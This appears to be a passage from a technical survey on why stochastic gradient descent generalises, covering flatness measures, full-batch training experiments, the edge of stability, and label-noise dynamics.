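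Researchers are still looking for a better measure of flatness. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, count the steep directions, giving shallow ones little weight. They show that this count captures the gap between training and test loss when a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, under further assumptions about its errors. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure but cites work in which some of the flattest models fail to generalise. Mathematical guarantees based on the stability of flat minima exist for only a few kinds of network, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that these guarantees still change when the weights are rescaled.

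### Training without mini-batch noise

If noise were necessary for good generalisation, gradient descent on the full training set should generalise badly, and with standard settings it does. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and then improved the full-batch method step by step.

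| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, standard settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

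Longer training and the limit on the gradient closed about nine tenths of the gap. They also brought the training loss to about the same level as with SGD, so most of the original difference came from optimisation. The gradient penalty closed the rest. It adds to the loss

(η/4m) Σ |∇L_B|²,

where the sum runs over m fixed blocks of training examples and L_B is the loss on one block. The formula comes from earlier calculations of how SGD with steps of finite size differs, on average, from a smooth descent. The mean of |∇L_B|² equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the block gradients. The penalty therefore favours weights at which different blocks agree, which is an effect of mini-batches that doesn't require any randomness in training. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has this bias.

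The data augmentation in these runs was still random. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by preparing ten fixed variants of every image in advance. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Without any augmentation, the figures were 89.17% for the full batch and 90.07% for carefully tuned SGD. Adding uniform noise, as in Langevin dynamics, to the standard full-batch run lowered the accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, so this noise was no substitute for mini-batches.

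These experiments show that noise isn't necessary, at least for this kind of image classifier. It can still be useful, since full-batch training took ten times as many passes through the data and needed an explicit penalty. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a much larger gap in test accuracy, 32.71% for full-batch training and 85.52% for SGD, and treats it as evidence that noise helps. But the full-batch network had not fitted its training data either, so the gap mainly reflects poor optimisation. The same paper's comparison of batch sizes is better evidence, because all the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Those trained with batches of 32 were 2.25 percentage points more accurate on test data than those trained with batches of 2,048.

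### Choosing networks at random

Perhaps most of the weight settings that fit a training set generalise well, in which case the optimiser matters less. Mingard and colleagues investigated this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a small test set, typically 100 images after training on 10,000. For each function they estimated the probability that SGD finds it, and the Bayesian probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits the training set. Drawing a random network that fits the training set is the Gibbs algorithm from perceptron theory.

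The two probabilities correlated closely. With two classes, 100 images have 2^100 possible labellings, but a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability under both methods. These functions were simple and had low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias". This supports the idea that volume matters, because a function's Bayesian probability is its share of the random weights that fit the data. Rescaling doesn't affect this share, since it counts all the weight settings that compute the function, not just those near one minimum. The argument doesn't involve noise. The match is only approximate, so the choice of optimiser can still make some difference.

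Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their simplest method draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. If each draw had a 50% chance of classifying any given example correctly, fitting 10 examples would take about 1,000 draws and fitting 30 would take about a billion, so they could test the method only on very small training sets. On these, this method and another gradient-free search generalised about as well as SGD.

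In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein separated the effects of the architecture from those of the optimiser, again with few training examples. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when trained with random search, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods, which they attributed to the architecture. SGD therefore adds a bias, although their comparison doesn't show whether this bias comes from the noise or from following the gradient.

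### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can also favour flatter regions without noise. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training typically raises the largest curvature until it reaches 2/η, the same instability threshold that makes warm-up necessary. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Once the largest curvature reaches the threshold, it stays near it, and the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

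The valley model of learning-rate decay, with loss c(y) + a(y)x²/2, helps to explain why training does not diverge when the curvature a becomes too high. Suppose the valley narrows as its floor descends, so that progress along y raises a. Whenever x is not zero, the term a(y)x²/2 pushes y back towards the wider part of the valley. Once a exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, x oscillates with growing amplitude and the push strengthens. This moves y back until a falls below 2/η and the oscillations shrink. Huang and Deng call this self-stabilisation and trace it to cubic terms in the loss.

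In 2025 Cohen, Alex Damian and others published a theory of the average path through these oscillations, which they called the central flow. When one direction is unstable, it is

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w),

where S is the largest curvature and σ² is the mean square of the oscillation. Below the edge σ² is zero, and at the edge it takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. In their experiments this smooth path closely matched the average course of real training. The derivation is informal, so the theory rests mainly on that agreement.

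The push towards wider parts of the valley resembles the effect of a temperature, but it comes from deterministic oscillations that disappear as the steps become infinitely small. Langevin dynamics at zero temperature would descend with no limit on the curvature.

Mini-batch noise strengthens the push. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) calculates that SGD holds the largest curvature below 2/η by

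ΔS = ηβσᵤ²/(4α),

where α is the rate at which the curvature would otherwise rise, β is the strength of self-stabilisation and σᵤ² is the noise variance in the steepest direction. With η = 0.01, α = 1, β = 10,000 and σᵤ² = 0.5, the curvature settles 12.5 below the threshold of 200. Halving the batch size doubles σᵤ² and so doubles the gap. Experiments on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks confirmed the predicted dependence on batch size.

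Mini-batches can make a minimum unstable even when the network fits every example perfectly there. Suppose the loss on one training example is 3w²/2 and the loss on another is always zero. The average curvature is 1.5, so full-batch gradient descent with η = 1 multiplies w by −0.5 at every step and converges. SGD with one example per batch multiplies w by −2 each time it draws the first example, so any displacement from the minimum grows. Under the small-step formula of Mori and colleagues, SGD would not escape this minimum, but finite steps make it unstable.

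### Label noise and other roles for noise

In label-noise SGD, the training program adds a fresh random error to the correct outputs at every step, so noise remains even after the network has fitted its data. Take the two-weight network aφ(wx) again, with x = 1 and a correct output of 1. Let r be the difference between the network's output and the noisy label. One step changes a to a − ηrw and w to w − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

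new (a² − w²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − w²).

The imbalance between the weights shrinks whenever r is not zero. With η = 0.01 and label errors of ±0.5, it halves about every 28,000 steps, and the weights drift along the curve aw = 1 towards a = w = 1, the flattest point. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the drift stops. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change.

In this example the drift makes the minimum flatter but leaves the function the same, so it cannot improve generalisation. The drift can help when different solutions compute different functions. Suppose each coefficient βᵢ of a linear model is a product uᵢvᵢ. For a given βᵢ, the smallest possible value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² is 2|βᵢ|. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the solution with the lowest total curvature is therefore the one with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|. Such solutions tend to have many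 coefficients equal to zero, which helps if the true rule depends on only a few inputs. Huang and Deng warn that the drift is not always towards flat minima, because the preference depends on the model and can reverse when the label noise is uneven.

Some researchers think that mini-batch noise is useful because it carries information about the data. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) compares it to the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeats a calculation on random subsamples to see how much the result varies. If the gradient changes a lot between mini-batches, the solution probably depends on chance features of the training set, and the noise tends to push SGD away from it. The gradient penalty in the full-batch experiments also favours weights at which different blocks of data give similar gradients.

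The structure of the noise can matter too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites Wang and Jacot's result that, in networks without nonlinear units, mini-batch noise cannot move the weights from a simpler solution (a matrix of lower rank) to a more complex one, whereas Langevin noise sometimes does. In this case, the bias towards simplicity comes from a difference between SGD and a thermal system.

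The effect of training noise on generalisation probably depends on how often training repeats its data. Vyas and colleagues studied convolutional networks and transformers trained on each example only once. When they switched from high noise to low noise partway through training, the networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. Small batches gave no lasting benefit beyond saving computation. Large language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times, so noise may have little influence on how well they generalise.
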